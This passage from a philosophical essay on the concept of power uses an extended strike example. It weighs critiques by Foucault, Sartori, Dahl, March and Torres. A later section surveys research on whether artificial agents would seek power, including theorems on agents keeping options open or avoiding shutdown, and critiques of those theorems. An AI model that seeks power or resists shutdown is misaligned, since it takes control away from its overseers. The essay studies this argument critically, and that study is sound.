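Governments have made calculations like this. British coal miners won a national strike in 1972, after coal shortages led to power cuts. In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government backed down over pit closures, partly because it had too little coal in stock to face a strike. It then built up large stocks at the power stations, and when most of the miners went on strike in March 1984, it was able to hold out for a year and win. The test was imperfect, because many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. But ministers had estimated the miners' power before deciding whether to fight, so they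 cannot just have been describing the result.

Laboratory experiments provide cleaner tests. Researchers working with Richard Emerson's theory of dependence put people into trading networks where some had more possible partners than others, so the researchers knew who was better placed before trading began. *Interpersonal Power* reports that people in stronger positions got more out of the exchanges, but consistently less than their positions allowed, partly because they became committed to their partners and cared about being fair. If having power just meant getting more, researchers could not have found that people tend not to use all the power they have.

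People who compare the power of different agents risk circularity, but they can avoid it by measuring power independently of the results. The claim that nearly everyone has some power avoids circularity only because nobody uses it to explain who won.

### "Power is everywhere"

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault wrote that "power is everywhere". He meant that it comes from everywhere, including families and workshops as well as the state, not that it includes everything. One might suspect that he found power everywhere only because he defined it so broadly. If one person has power over another whenever she affects what the other does, then a baker who talks a friend into going to the pub has power over him. We could say without any research that every factory contains power of that kind.

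Stachowiak, in *Is Power Everywhere?* (2016), identifies and criticises two ways in which Foucault tried to justify the claim over the years. He calls one of them *historiosophical*, meaning that it rests on a philosophy of history. Foucault put forward such a philosophy in a 1971 essay on Nietzsche, where he wrote that humanity moves from one domination to another rather than progressing from fighting to the rule of law. Almost anything can seem to confirm a view like this. Someone who sees every set of rules as a victory for one side will find domination in the bread union's new contract as easily as in the biscuit union's defeat.

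The other justification is based on *social differentiation*, the many ways in which people in a society differ. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault wrote that relations of power depend on differences in status, wealth, skill and the like, and that a society without such relations could exist only as an abstraction. Every known society does have these differences. But a difference gives someone power only if they can use it. The members of the two unions had different skills, some in baking bread and others in baking biscuits, but this gave neither union power over the other. So we would need a further argument to show that power exists wherever people differ.

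Foucault's claim becomes more interesting if we define power more narrowly. We could say, for example, that two people are in a relation of power only if one shapes the other's choices much more than the reverse. By that definition, a baker and his foreman are usually in a relation of power, but two bakers who decide together which pub to go to are not. We would then have to find out how many relationships in the factory are like the one with the foreman, and the answer might surprise us.

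A broad definition can be a useful place to start, as long as we add conditions when a question calls for them. People go wrong when they forget to add them. If we defined politics as any attempt to manage relations of power between other people, a father who stops his older son from bullying the younger one would be engaged in politics, but it would be wrong to conclude that families work like parliaments.

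The ubiquity claim is about abilities, so unlike Foucault's claim, it applies even to a lone castaway. It depends a good deal on its definitions, as Giddens's argument did, but how many people have an effective option is a factual question. The doctors could not have learned from a definition whether a man who had lost control of his eyes would be able to spell.

### Covering more and saying less

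The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori discussed a related problem in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). The more features a concept requires, the fewer things it covers. To compare more countries or kinds of organisation, we can drop some of the features, but the broader concept then tells us less about each case. Sartori called this moving up a *ladder of abstraction* and accepted it. He objected to *conceptual stretching*, in which people apply a concept to more cases without admitting that they have given anything up, so that its meaning becomes vague.

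Here is a short ladder for the unions:

| Description | What it requires | Who fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Has some power | At least one effective option | Both unions, both employers, the castaway |
| Has power over an employer | An option that affects what the employer does | Both unions |
| Can outlast its employer | Enough strike pay to last longer than the employer's stock | The bread union |

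The description at the top is fine, provided we don't expect too much of it. Suppose the manager of the biscuit factory tells her workers that they have power too, and so have no reason to complain about hers. They do have power in the broad sense, but she stretches the concept, because her conclusion would follow only if their power were much closer to equal.

Sartori was especially wary of concepts with no opposite. One of his examples was "group", which some political scientists had used so broadly that everything in politics counted as the work of groups. Locke's definition of power as the ability to make or receive any change has a similar problem, because even a stone can receive a change. "Power" in the ubiquity claim does have an opposite, because an incapacitated agent, such as a person under anaesthetic, has no power. But we rarely need to distinguish the agents we study from incapacitated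 ones.

Some political scientists had doubted even earlier that power was one thing. Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that because people in so many times and places have had a word for power, we are tempted to think they had all observed the same "Thing", but he suspected they might have observed many different things. William Riker complained in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) that scholars were "still not at all sure" what they were talking about. But he welcomed the formal definitions that Dahl and others had recently proposed, because they let scholars state exactly where they disagreed.

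By Dahl's definition, the biscuit union had no power over pay, because it did not get its employer to do anything about pay that he would not have done anyway. If power is an ability, the union may have had some and wasted it by striking in October, when the warehouse was full. So two people may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the union had power.

### Can power predict who will win?

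In *The Power of Power* (1966), the American political scientist James March asked when the concept of power helps us predict what groups will decide. He compared six classes of models. We can see how they differ by supposing that the bread union and its employer negotiate pay every year.

In *chance* models, nobody has any power and the results are random. They show the risk of judging power by past success. If 64 unions each have an even chance of winning every year, on average one of them will win six years in a row, and people will probably call it powerful.

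In *basic force* models, both sides always use all their power, and the result is an average of what they want, weighted by how much power each has. Suppose the union has twice as much power as the employer. If it asks for 6 per cent and the employer offers nothing, the model predicts a rise of

(2 × 6 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 4 per cent.

If the union asks for 9 per cent the next year and the employer offers 3, the model predicts 7. That prediction is easy to test, but such predictions are often wrong because people seldom use all their power on every question.

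*Force activation* models allow for this by treating power as something people can hold in reserve. If the second rise is only 5 per cent, we can say that the union didn't use all its power. But we could say something similar about any result, so the model predicts nothing unless it specifies beforehand when people will hold back.

In other models, power changes over time. In *force conditioning* models, winning makes people more powerful, because others come to expect them to win. In *force depletion* models, people use up their power by exercising it. After the nine-day strike, the employer may give in sooner next year, but the union will have less money for strike pay. To predict what will happen, we need to know which effect is larger.

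March's sixth class, *process* models, describes how people reach a decision, for example by trading favours or solving a problem together. In these models, how much power each person has may hardly matter.

March concluded that power was a disappointing concept. He thought it useful in some situations but not much help in understanding complicated systems of decision-making. He also warned against using "power" as a name for whatever a model had failed to explain.

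This is a serious criticism of comparisons of power, because people make them largely to predict who will get their way. It doesn't apply to the ubiquity claim, but only because no such predictions follow from that claim.

*Interpersonal Power* offers a partial reply. It supports March's view that treating force, influence, authority and other kinds of power as a single process is unproductive. But it attributes the poor results to theories that equated power with causing people to do things, and reports that theories of bargaining and exchange have done better. These theories predict, for example, that people are more likely to use power when more is at stake and when they lose less by using it. The evidence largely supports these predictions, though most of it comes from relationships that people are free to leave.

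The article also describes work by Samuel Bacharach and Edward Lawler, who distinguished between the relative power of two sides and their total power, which is the sum of the resources they control. They argued that the stronger side is more likely to punish the other as its advantage grows, but less likely to do so as total power grows. So a union and an employer who could ruin each other may be more cautious than a pair who could do each other only minor harm. We could not state this prediction if we asked only which side was stronger.

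In *The End of Power*, Torres (2020) goes further than March and calls the concept of power superfluous. He argues that its meaning changes with every debate, so it cannot explain anything, and that other concepts explain the same things better. In his view, oppression, exploitation and control are not examples of power.

This is partly true. Once we know about the eight weeks' worth of biscuits and the six weeks of strike pay, saying that the employer had more power adds little to our explanation. But a general concept lets us compare cases that have few details in common, and we would need a word for what they share even if we didn't call it power. For example, a biscuit manufacturer with a full warehouse, a government with plenty of coal and a landlord with no loan to repay can all hold out for a long time against people who withhold something from them.

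Torres says he could not prove his conclusion, and that we can only arrive at it by working through the theories. He also thinks power is too essential an idea to give up altogether. These views may be consistent, since an idea can be indispensable in everyday life without being useful in science. But political scientists also want to know what people could have done, and without the word "power" they would have to ask the same questions using "could".

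### If power is useful by definition

Philosophers of artificial intelligence have had a similar dispute about triviality. Some researchers argue that artificial agents would seek power whatever their final goals were, because power helps with nearly any goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without loss to yourself, then power is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful is "uninteresting".

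Tarsney's own definitions depend only on the range of lotteries, or probabilities of different outcomes, that an agent can choose from, and not on the agent's goals. He proves that an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to choose a situation in which it keeps all its existing lotteries and gains some new ones. He admits the proof is fairly elementary, but gives two reasons to find the result interesting.

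The result implies that an agent will accept at least a small risk of something bad to get into a situation that would extend its range in every direction, unless it does not care what happens. The result also covers several more specific claims, such as the claim that agents with many different goals would benefit from surviving or from getting free information.

Tarsney also accepts that real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others. If the bread union merged with a bigger union, it might get a larger strike fund but lose the right to call its own strikes. We couldn't then say that it had kept all its old options and gained new ones.

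Tarsney proves that comparing such positions by giving each a score will not always let us predict what agents are likely to choose. A version of his proof works for the biscuit union. Suppose an arbitrator will settle the dispute by drawing lots between four outcomes: a pay rise, a shorter week, a better pension and redundancies. The arbitrator offers the union one of two rights. With a *veto*, it can remove one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With a *boost*, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

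| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of avoiding redundancies | 1 | 5/6 |
| Highest chance of a shorter week | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over sets of outcomes | 31/48 | 31/48 |
| POWER (rewards from 0 to 1) | 3/5 | 3/5 |

A union that cares only about avoiding redundancies should take the veto, and one that cares only about getting a shorter week should take the boost. The average over sets of outcomes and Turner's POWER measure both give the two rights the same score, but a union with unknown goals isn't necessarily equally likely to choose either. If most unions dread one outcome and don't much mind which of the others they get, most will choose the veto, whichever outcome each dreads. If most instead have one favourite outcome and think the rest equally bad, most will choose the boost.

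Tarsney shows that the same problem arises whenever there are at least three possible outcomes. We can rank every situation by power, but we can't use any complete ranking to reliably predict which situations agents will prefer unless we know something about their goals. This limits comparisons of power, but it doesn't affect the one between the bread union and the biscuit union, because both wanted the same thing and we were comparing their power to get it.

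Tarsney thinks power would predict more about agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. It would predict less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face many obstacles and have to give up other things, such as a quiet life, to gain power.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that people who discuss artificial agents fail to distinguish three kinds of power. An agent may control resources that matter to people, it may be in a good position to achieve its own goal even if things go wrong, or it may be in a good position to achieve many different goals. The president of the United States controls enormous resources, but the job would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. A traveller who can afford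 a taxi controls very little, but is in a better position to reach the airport if the bus breaks down. Simply calling an agent powerful therefore leaves unclear which kind of power we mean.

An agent may not seek power even if power would help it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that mathematical results about power-seeking fall well short of showing that artificial agents would take power from humanity. Some of the theorems show only that certain agents would keep their options open or avoid being shut down. Many also leave out how designers would influence an agent's goals and whether the agent might have moral reasons to hold back. Tarsney's conclusions are compatible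 with much of this, since he defends only one premise of the argument that powerful artificial agents would be dangerous.

Thorstad's point also applies to people. The biscuit union's treasurer might be able to double the strike fund by stealing from the pension scheme, but we cannot predict from this that she will. Knowing how much power someone has helps us work out what they could do, but to predict what they will do, we also need to know what they care about.

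### What could they have done?

Most of these critics assume that we need the concept of power to explain or predict events. The practical, moral and evaluative uses that Peter Morriss listed are different, because they often depend on things people could do but never will.

For example, the bread union could also have won longer breaks, but it didn't ask for them. That leaves no event to explain, but a member deciding what to ask for next year would like to know that the union could have won longer breaks.

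After their defeat, the members of the biscuit union may want to know whether to blame the leader who called the strike in October. They already know why it failed, but they still need to find out whether she could have waited until January and whether she could have known that the warehouse would hold fewer biscuits by then. If the law required her to call the strike within four weeks of a September vote, she would have a good excuse.

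The same is true when we judge whole societies. Two countries may both have gone ten years without a strike, but workers in one may be free to strike and not want to, while workers in the other may know that the police would arrest them if they tried.

The ubiquity claim plays a small part in these judgements. If it is true, it makes sense to ask what anyone who can act could have done, even if the answer is very little.

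Using the concept this way brings values into it. Lukes and Haglund argue that every conception of power reflects some moral or political point of view, and that Dowding's supposedly neutral definitions discourage people from asking certain political questions. If we say that the owner of the biscuit factory was lucky to have a full warehouse, for instance, we may not think to ask who filled it. Perhaps the managers built up stock over the summer because they knew the union would ask for a rise, in which case the owner's advantage wasn't only luck.

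A socialist and a free-market economist could still count the boxes in the warehouse and agree that they would last eight weeks, even if they disagreed about how much a new canteen was worth.
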